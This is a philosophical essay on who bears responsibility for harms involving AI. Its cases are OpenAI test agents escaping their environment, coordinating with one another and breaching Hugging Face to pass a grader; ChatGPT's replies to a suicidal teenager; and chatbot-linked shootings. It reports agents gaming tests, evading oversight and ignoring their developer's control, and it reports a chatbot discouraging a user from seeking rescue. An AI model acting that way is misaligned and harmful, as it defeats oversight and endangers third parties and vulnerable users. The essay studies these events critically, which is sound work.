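OpenAI did not control the attack, but it decided whether to run the test, how many agents to start, how long to leave them running and which safeguards to switch on. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on the choices people make about a technology, not on its complexity. Even Sparrow concludes that if nobody can answer for what a machine does, the people who use it anyway have done something wrong.

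OpenAI's account shows that it had alternatives. It ran the test without the protections it applies when customers use its models. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce how often a model tried to break into surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, which it ran on much of its other work but not on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve them.

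The company can defend some of these choices. A developer has to remove a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, and critics generally want AI companies to look for dangerous abilities before release. But this does not explain the missing monitors, since a hacking test can be monitored without making the model any worse at hacking.

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps. On their view, some harms caused by machines are nobody's fault, as with many accidents, so the absence of blame is not a gap. In other cases, someone designed, built or regulated the machine badly and is indirectly to blame. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine is not safe enough for its risks to be morally acceptable.

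A defender of Matthias could reply that OpenAI may be to blame for taking a risk, but that this still leaves nobody responsible for the break-in itself. Suppose another company ran the same test with the same safeguards and its agents happened to give up. It took the same risk, so by this reasoning it deserves the same blame, although it harmed no one. The same puzzle arises when two people drive drunk and only one of them kills a pedestrian. Philosophers call it moral luck and have argued about it for decades without agreeing, but nobody concludes from it that the driver who killed someone is not to blame. If the puzzle does reveal a gap in responsibility, that gap exists without learning machines too.

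### What OpenAI could have expected

The argument from choice only works if OpenAI had reason to think the test was dangerous, and it had some. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet where they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the evaluation did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI paused some tests, closed the security hole it had found, then let testing resume. The agents found new ways out within about a day.

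OpenAI could not have known from any of this that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack another company. The attack seems to have surprised even a specialist, since one of METR's investigators published an essay in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI only had to foresee the kind of harm, and whether it could have done so depends on how broadly we describe that kind. "Something might go wrong" is too broad because it would make every accident foreseeable, but a description as narrow as "seven hundred agents will attack Hugging Face to learn about a grader" would make almost none foreseeable.

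A sensible way to choose between the descriptions is to ask which would have changed what a careful company did. The precautions against agents getting onto the internet and interfering with other people's computers are much the same whether the victim is Hugging Face or a hospital. By early July, OpenAI had evidence that its agents could get out, so it did not need to predict where they would go next.

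But different people at OpenAI knew different things. The company says in its report that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Yet a team had noticed such activity in May, and on-call staff had traced an alert to it in June. This information did not reach the people who decided to restart. This is the problem of many hands again, and the lack of a good way to pass on such news would not excuse the company. OpenAI more or less concedes this, saying that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the incident and that it has since written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a test.

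The staff on duty may have made an ordinary mistake. An alert that looks like an obvious warning in August may have been one of a great many in June, and the people who read it did not know a break-in would follow. The later decision to resume testing with no monitor reading the agents' reasoning is harder to call an ordinary mistake, because the agents had already disrupted the company's own systems by then.

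### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored clear signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

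The suit has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI broke this law by endangering the public and misleading it about safety. The second is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, repayment of money improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

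Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the figure of 80 is right, it is hard to argue that nobody could have predicted such behaviour. But "losing control" could cover anything from a trivial breach of the rules to an attack on another company, and only incidents from before July are evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen that month.

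OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

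There is good evidence that the problem is common. Anthropic has reported incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This weakens the complaint that OpenAI was uniquely reckless. It may also help OpenAI if nobody in the industry yet knows how to prevent such behaviour, because we usually judge care partly by what others in the same position manage to do, although a whole industry can be careless. But it undermines the claim that the attack was unforeseeable, since the more often agents at other companies had escaped, the more reason OpenAI had to expect that its own would.

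*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, announced that 15 states were also demanding answers about the breach. A court can force a company to hand over records, so what these states and California can prove will matter more to the moral question than the verdict. A judge might find that loose agents are not legally a public nuisance even if OpenAI was careless, or might impose orders to protect the public without deciding how much blame anyone deserves.

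### Whether anyone was supervising

Sven Nyholm gives a different argument against the responsibility gap in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He thinks that machines usually act under people's supervision, not alone as Matthias and Sparrow picture them. A self-driving car makes decisions of a sort, but people start the activity, give the car its goal, watch how it does, and can stop it or change how it works. Nyholm concludes that we should look to these supervisors when things go wrong.

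OpenAI set the agents' goal and could stop them, which it did once it understood what was happening. But the agents had stopped deferring to it. They took assignments from one another, and a single agent handed out about a tenth of them while it was active. It is a stretch to describe OpenAI and the agents as partners by the time of the attack.

Still, the agents were pursuing a passing mark, which was recognisably a goal that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it. The company had therefore unintentionally rewarded behaviour much like what later led to the attack, so its responsibility seems closer to a bad manager's than to a bystander's.

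OpenAI is responsible for its agents even though it was not watching them, just as a supervisor who falls asleep is still the supervisor and is to blame for sleeping. It would be different if nobody could have kept watch. The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators could not read them without AI tools, even after the event. But OpenAI chose to start tens of thousands of agents at once and let many of them run for days. A company that can't supervise that many agents should start fewer or use an automated system to help supervise them. OpenAI says it now has such a system.

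Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025) that harm by an AI system typically leaves us with many responsible parties and the practical problem of dealing with them all. Here they might include the researchers who started the test, the staff who let it continue in June, the leaders who approved the restart, and whoever decided that the monitors didn't need to run. If *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* is right that sharing responsibility need not reduce it, none of these people is necessarily less responsible because the others were involved.

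Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) helps explain why it can still feel as if nobody is to blame. He thinks the usual concept combines two situations that we should distinguish. In a metaphysical gap nobody is responsible, while in an epistemic gap someone is, but we can't find out who. Much of the apparent gap in the Hugging Face case is epistemic, because outsiders don't know who saw which warning. Better records and a wider investigation could close an epistemic gap, but no evidence would close a metaphysical one.

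### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose OpenAI had done everything right. It had run its best monitors and followed up every alert, and the agents still got out by a route nobody could have imagined. Most of the replies so far would no longer apply, because they depend on some earlier carelessness. Would OpenAI owe Hugging Face anything?

Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that it would. When a small child breaks a neighbour's window, a parent apologises and offers to pay, even if no reasonable parent could have prevented it. We would think badly of a parent who shrugged and said that it was not her fault. Goetze calls this kind of tie moral entanglement. The parent's relationship to the child ties her to what the child does, and he thinks that people who build autonomous systems are similarly tied to what those systems do. They therefore owe an explanation, an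 apology and help in repairing the damage.

The comparison with parents is least convincing for individual engineers. A parent's tie to a child is deep and lasts for life, while an engineer may work on one part of a model for six months and then leave for a competitor. The comparison works better for the company, which chose to make the model, hopes to profit from the research, and will still be there after the engineer leaves.

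In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener suggests that someone connected to a harm can make herself answerable for it by declaring that she is, much as a patient can make an operation morally permissible by consenting to it. She can do this even after the event and even if she was not at fault. The victims are then entitled to an explanation from her that they could not have demanded before.

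OpenAI did something like this when it told Hugging Face that its agents were behind the attack, let outside investigators in and published a long report. But if answerability depends on a declaration, a company can choose how much to declare. It might answer fully for the incident that made the news and say little about dozens of others, which is roughly what California accuses OpenAI of doing. On Goetze's account, however, companies owe a response whether they volunteer it or not. Antony Duff's view that we must answer even for accidental harm leads to the same result.

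A careless company may also use the idea of faultless responsibility to present itself as an unlucky parent, sorry for what happened but not to blame for it. OpenAI's phrase "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world" comes close to this, since a warning shot is something that happens to you, though the same report admits to specific failures. A company that makes the kind of apology Goetze describes should still give an honest account of any fault.

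Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, yet it had to investigate the intrusion, shut the agents out and tell its customers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* calls for quick compensation, which seems right here even if the experiment was reasonable.

### Whether some gaps are worth having

John Danaher, unusually, thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients should get the only available ventilator. Whoever decides will feel guilty and face the anger of the family whose relative goes without. Danaher suggests that if a machine made the choice, nobody would have to bear that burden, and that this might be a good reason to delegate some such choices.

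A family would probably not be consoled to learn that a machine had turned their father down, and the hospital would still have chosen how the machine ranks patients. Danaher also defends only some responsibility gaps, and his defence does not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were cheating on a test rather than facing a tragic choice.

A more practical argument for tolerance would be that testing dangerous models is valuable and even careful tests will occasionally go wrong, so we should accept a few blameless accidents in order to learn what the models can do. We accept something like this for new medicines, but medical researchers get their volunteers' consent first, and independent committees review the trials. Without some equivalent, an AI company that asks the public to tolerate its accidents is asking people to accept a level of risk that the company alone has chosen.

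There is also evidence that people behave worse when they act through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people could earn more money by reporting a higher die roll than the one they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When they could instead hand the reporting to a machine and set it a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16% were honest. Most got the machine to lie without having to tell it to. We should expect companies to give their agents vague goals if they came to believe that nobody is to blame for what an agent does in pursuit of them.

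### How people divide the blame

Ordinary people blame machines, even though, according to the gap argument, they cannot properly do so. *Blaming Humans and Machines*, by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2023), reports three studies in which 1,153 participants said how much they blamed an AI system, its designer and its user for harm the system had done. Participants blamed the designer and the user more when they thought the system's behaviour was unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. Their blame for the system depended instead on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response at all. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much they blamed any of the three.

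In these studies, the people behind the machine got more of the blame as the harm got worse, so companies may struggle to shift blame onto their agents by describing them as independent.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier, less reassuring experiment. It asked people about imagined crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. If both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated systems. A company could benefit from that leniency whenever there is also a human to blame, such as an employee who dismissed an alert.

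Results like these can help predict where public anger is likely to fall and how a jury might react. They also show that plenty of people don't share the view that machines can't deserve blame, so that view needs a philosophical argument. But they can't establish who deserves blame, because most people could blame the driver in Awad's crashes more than he deserved. The participants were also judging short invented stories in which the researchers had stipulated who did what, whereas the hardest part of the Hugging Face case is finding out what OpenAI's staff knew when they let the tests resume in July.

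## The death of Adam Raine and harm to a product's own users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Unlike Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, Adam chose to use ChatGPT, and the final act was his own. OpenAI both developed and deployed ChatGPT, with no other company between it and Adam. Much of the dispute is about how far a user's choices reduce the company's responsibility.

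### What his parents allege

According to Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By the end of the year he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. His parents quote replies in which ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to stop him, and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

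They trace these replies to OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It remembered personal details from earlier conversations unless the user turned this off, and it wrote as if it had feelings. It also tended to flatter people and agree with them, a fault called sycophancy. The Raines cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update released about two weeks after Adam died.

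OpenAI had also changed ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to produce content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024 it replaced them with rules that told ChatGPT to let distressed users feel heard, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The Raines describe this as dismantling a safeguard. But a ban on encouraging self-harm is not obviously a ban on discussing it with someone in distress, and the later rules still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable it. If the replies are quoted accurately, ChatGPT broke both the old rules and the new ones.

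The Raines' claim about testing is more damaging. Citing press reports, they say that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to the day before a Google event, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to a week. When testers asked for self-harm instructions in a single question, GPT-4o scored 100% for safety. In longer conversations it scored 73.5%, according to results OpenAI published in August 2025.

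Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's automated systems also classified 377 of Adam's messages as self-harm content. His parents say those systems never stopped a conversation, though ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In November 2025 it told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). *OpenAI denies responsibility for teen’s suicide death* (2025) reports that the company attributes his death mainly to his own behaviour and his mental health history. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts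 under seal, and readers can't tell from the complaint alone how typical the quoted replies were.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that the controls send parents safety notifications, that the company now tests its models on simulated long conversations, and that adults will soon be able to name someone for the company to alert. The Raines object that the controls protect only children whose parents find them and turn them on.

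Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December 2026 their case was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits before a San Francisco judge. No court has decided whether OpenAI was at fault for Adam's death. The company argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability for defective products. That could decide whether OpenAI has to pay damages, but it makes little moral difference, since a company can also be careless in providing a service.

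Megan Garcia brought an earlier lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. Emotional attachment is much of what such an app offers, so its developer can hardly call attachment an unexpected use, whereas Adam first used ChatGPT for help with homework. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, the judge also kept the app's two founders in the case because of their personal involvement. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was to blame.

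### Adam's act and OpenAI's design

When someone's conduct leads to harm through another person's free and informed choice, we usually blame only the person who made that choice. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not to blame if the buyer attacks someone with it. OpenAI's defence relies on this idea, but Adam was a child in a crisis. His choice was not fully free, and what ChatGPT had told him influenced it.

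A closer comparison is with an adult who becomes a troubled teenager's confidant and talks him out of alerting his family. We would not excuse that adult, even though the boy took the final step himself. If ChatGPT cannot deserve blame, any blame for its replies belongs to those who decided how to train it, what to test and when to release it.

OpenAI did not choose ChatGPT's words, and its rules forbade some of them, so the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, goes too far when he says, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The memory feature and the instruction to keep talking were deliberate, but the flattery and the weakening safeguards look more like faults. A company can still be to blame for a fault it did not intend, as a carmaker can be if its brakes fail because it did not test them properly.

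### Users the company knows to be vulnerable

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It published this estimate only after Adam's death, but it had been writing rules about self-harm since 2022, so it already knew that such conversations took place. It also expected teenagers to use the product. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that its app carried age ratings of 12+ and 13+. A company that admits teenagers must protect its users more carefully than one that admits only less vulnerable people, and it cannot use the teenagers' vulnerability as an excuse for failing to do so.

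Specifying the extra care is harder. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor, told Fortune (2025) that society has agreed to let clinicians restrict patients' liberty to protect them. Chatbots have no such responsibility, he said, and mostly tell people to call a hotline. OpenAI should not have a doctor's power to detain people. If it called the police whenever someone mentioned death, many users would stop confiding in it, and some might then confide in nobody. But a company doesn't need special powers to stop its own product from making things worse. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and urging the user to contact someone they trust or, in the United States, to call or text the 988 crisis line.

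Whether ChatGPT should also end conversations with suicidal users is debatable. Someone in that state at three in the morning may have no one else to talk to, so OpenAI had a reasonable basis for instructing it to continue. But that instruction made long conversations more likely for the users in most danger, and OpenAI's safeguards worked worst in long conversations. A developer that decides its model should keep talking to suicidal people must first make sure that its safeguards keep working throughout long conversations.

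The 377 flagged messages suggest that OpenAI had information about Adam in particular. Perhaps no employee read them, but a hospital that puts alarms on its beds and assigns nobody to answer them cannot excuse itself by saying that no nurse knew. Human review would be expensive and would intrude on people's privacy. Spending five minutes on each of 1.2 million users a week would take about 2,500 full-time reviewers. But OpenAI could start with the most alarming accounts, which would surely include one with hundreds of flagged messages.

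The Raines also say that OpenAI's monitoring gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm risk of zero, although the image showed that he was in immediate danger. This weakens the claim that OpenAI knew what was happening that night, but it is evidence that the monitoring was unreliable.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is true, OpenAI will find it much harder to plead inexperience than it could in Adam's case, because it had a year to learn from Adam's death.

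### Warnings and terms of use

OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

A warning can shift responsibility to users who understand it and can reasonably be expected to follow it. Someone who reads "do not use this ladder on ice" can wait until the ice melts, and is largely to blame if he doesn't and falls. A ban on asking about self-harm is different, because the people most likely to break it are those least able to protect themselves. The ban also shows that OpenAI expected people to ask. The advice about sources of truth doesn't address the Raines' main complaint, which is not that ChatGPT gave Adam false information.

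Terms of use can matter in other cases. An adult who invents an elaborate story to get past a safeguard is partly responsible for what follows. A company can also use its terms as grounds for suspending an account or having a person review it. But a company that doesn't enforce a ban while a user breaks it hundreds of times can hardly use the ban as a defense after he dies.

A company's other statements can also undermine its warnings. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, four months after Florida did, mainly accusing it of making unfounded safety claims, some of them to parents. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the Raines' argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. If a company has encouraged parents to trust its product, a clause in terms of use that few of them read will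 not lower their expectations much.

### Certain harm and unpredictable victims

OpenAI could not have predicted in 2024 that Adam would be the one to come to harm, but a developer with enough users can be certain that some of them will get dangerous replies.

The hypothetical model described earlier, which fails in one conversation in a million, would give about 100 dangerous replies a day across 100 million conversations. If the failures are independent, the daily total will fall between about 80 and 120 on most days, and the chance of a day with none is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

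Scale also makes a flaw easier to find. Suppose a start-up has the same model but only 10,000 conversations a day. It will see a failure about once every hundred days and may dismiss it as a one-off. Testing would probably not help, because a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The start-up would need about three million test conversations to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. The large developer's users have that many conversations within a few hours, so it can learn of the flaw from ordinary use if it looks. The start-up might therefore be blameless for not knowing about a flaw that the large developer has no excuse for missing.

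Most dangerous replies would probably hurt nobody. In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. The Raines quote this as an admission of an epidemic, but Altman was not estimating how many deaths ChatGPT caused. When a large part of the world uses a product, many of the people who die by suicide will have used it, whether or not it harmed them.

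### Intended, reckless or accepted

Philosophers usually say that someone intends a harm only if the harm is their aim or a means to their aim. By that standard, a developer that is certain its product will harm some people can still release it without intending the harm. One test is whether the plan would have failed without the harm. OpenAI's plans for GPT-4o would have gone better if nobody had died, so it did not intend any deaths.

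The family's lawyers now allege intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time. They say OpenAI deliberately relaxed its safeguards, but a company can do that without intending anyone to be harmed. Emotional dependence is a harder case, because if OpenAI wanted users to grow attached to ChatGPT so that they would use it more, it intended the attachment and only the deaths were a side effect. Altman has denied that the company aims to maximise use.

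People can deserve serious blame for deaths they didn't intend if they were practically certain that their actions would cause them. Someone who throws a grenade into a crowd isn't excused by not knowing whom it would kill. Car makers are also certain that people will die in their cars, but we don't think of them as killers, so certainty alone can't be what makes the grenade thrower wicked. The difference is that cars bring large benefits, mostly to the people who bear the risk, and their makers are supposed to take every reasonable precaution. However useful cars are, a maker that leaves out a cheap part it knows would save lives is reckless, meaning that it knowingly takes an unjustified risk.

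Antidepressants are a closer comparison because they help many suicidal people and may make some of them worse. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed trials in children and teenagers. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% of those taking a placebo, and none died by suicide. The agency kept the drugs on the market with its most prominent warning. Society accepted that risk after researchers had measured it, and the doctors who prescribe the drugs are supposed to watch their patients. Nobody did this for Adam, and no comparable trial had measured how months of conversation with GPT-4o would affect a suicidal teenager. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as a treatment, but it knew that people were using it for emotional support.

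Whether OpenAI was reckless depends largely on when it learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. It said in August 2025 that it had learned this "over time". It was reckless if it knew before Adam's death and had a practical remedy that it did not use, and negligent if it did not know because it had cut its testing short to beat Google. The 73.5% score does not show whether OpenAI knew before Adam died, because OpenAI published it four months later. The score also does not mean that a quarter of ordinary conversations went wrong, since the testers were asking for harmful material. But OpenAI could have tested long conversations before the launch, and it could easily have foreseen that people would have them.

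### How far the defence succeeds

OpenAI can fairly say that ChatGPT also helps people. It had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, and some of them may be alive because it persuaded them to seek help, though such conversations don't lead to lawsuits. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI should never have released a chatbot, or that ChatGPT should refuse all talk of despair, but a poor reply to the Raines, because OpenAI could have offered nearly all the same benefits with safeguards that kept working in long conversations. Altman has said that tighter restrictions made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. That drawback is real, but modest compared with a risk of death.

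OpenAI can be excused for not identifying Adam as at risk when he was asking about geometry, because prediction has limits, but not for failing to respond once its own systems had flagged hundreds of his messages.

Altman also wants to "treat adult users like adults". John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of letting people run their own risks in *On Liberty* (1859), but he excluded children, so the principle cannot justify how ChatGPT treated Adam. Mill also thought we may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if he doesn't know of the danger and there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. A suicidal crisis can similarly distort what an adult wants, and it often passes. Respect for adults is still a good reason not to report everyone who discusses death, and to be wary of age checks that require every user to hand over identity documents.

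Doubt about causation is the most serious part of the defence. Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and OpenAI says he also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. Suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can know whether he would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT, so it would be wrong to say with confidence that OpenAI killed him.

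But OpenAI goes further than doubt and argues that ChatGPT did not contribute to his death. Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts does not rule out that ChatGPT later influenced him, and it made him the kind of user the safeguards were meant to protect. If his parents quote the chats accurately, he proposed something that he thought might lead someone to stop him, and ChatGPT discouraged it. That may have taken away a chance of rescue, even if no one can say how good a chance it was. OpenAI may also have wronged him whether or not ChatGPT changed the outcome, just as a doctor who ignores a patient's test results wrongs the patient even if the disease was incurable.

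## Violence planned with a chatbot's help

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The state identifies him as Phoenix Ikner, a student there, and alleges that ChatGPT helped him prepare. Adam Raine had chosen to use ChatGPT, but the people shot were bystanders, so OpenAI cannot argue that they broke its terms or ignored its warnings. It can, however, point out that the gunman meant to kill them, and many people would say that only the murderer is to blame for a murder.

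### Florida's case against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. His office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions about the publicity that shootings attract, the campus and his gun. It also alleges that, less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. Florida takes much of this from a lawsuit by the widow of one of the men killed, and no court has yet decided whether it is accurate.

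Only a few of the complaint's 309 paragraphs are about the shooting. Most of the rest concern children, users' dependence on ChatGPT and misleading advertising. Four of the ten counts rest on a consumer protection law, and the others are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims, fraud and public nuisance. Florida is seeking damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and court orders to stop the practices it objects to.

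Altman is a defendant in nine of the ten counts. Florida alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and overruled safety staff who wanted longer to test GPT-4o. That would be a serious fault, but Florida has not clearly connected it to the Tallahassee shooting. The gunman is not among the five people the state lists as having used GPT-4o "to devastating effect". OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is more relevant, because in it the company warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. OpenAI therefore knew about this kind of harm two years before the shooting, whatever it knew about this user.

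OpenAI says it trains its models to be safe and to decline some dangerous requests, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*. It has also said ChatGPT gave the gunman factual answers he could have found elsewhere and did not encourage him. In a separate federal lawsuit over the shooting, it argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

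No court has yet decided who was at fault in Florida's suit. OpenAI moved it to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Later that month, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that his request focuses on escaped agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, and on children's data. The state court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

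State prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation in spring 2026 after reading the gunman's chats. In late September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described criminal charges only as a possibility. Uthmeier also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). This suggests he is not confident that existing criminal law covers what OpenAI did.

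### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

OpenAI knew much more about the person who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. According to police, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school, and then herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025.

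The company banned her account but did not tell the police. After the attack, it said that it reported users only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not seen one in her case. It also found that she had opened a second account.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026, seeking money for Tumbler Ridge's recovery and a court order changing how the company handles such conversations. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Its evidence comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If the whistleblowers are right, OpenAI would have to defend its decision not to contact the police, and couldn't claim, as it does about Tallahassee, that it had no way of knowing.

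Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its reporting criteria and could now report someone who had not mentioned a target, means or date. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI never delivered the promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

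A company can improve a rule after a disaster without having been to blame for the old one, but OpenAI could have noticed a flaw in this rule beforehand. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so staff who followed the rule would stay silent about the plans that police had the most time to stop. Outsiders can't tell whether Van Rootselaar had any such plan in June 2025.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says that OpenAI refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT told the shooter "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it". Two sentences are little to judge a long exchange by, though these sound damning. A company facing lawsuits also has legal reasons to disclose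 records only through a court. Still, if Antony Duff is right that we must answer even for harm we caused by accident, OpenAI owes the town an account of what its staff read and why they decided as they did.

### When someone else's free act breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of why blame usually stops at the last wrongdoer. In their example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze then spreads the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. Hart and Honoré argued that when someone acts freely, knows what he is doing and intends the harm, we trace the harm back to him and no further.

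On this account, the gunman in Tallahassee caused the deaths there and OpenAI did not. The rule rightly treats adults as responsible for what they do. Without it, teachers, shopkeepers and librarians would have to worry about what any student or customer might one day choose to do.

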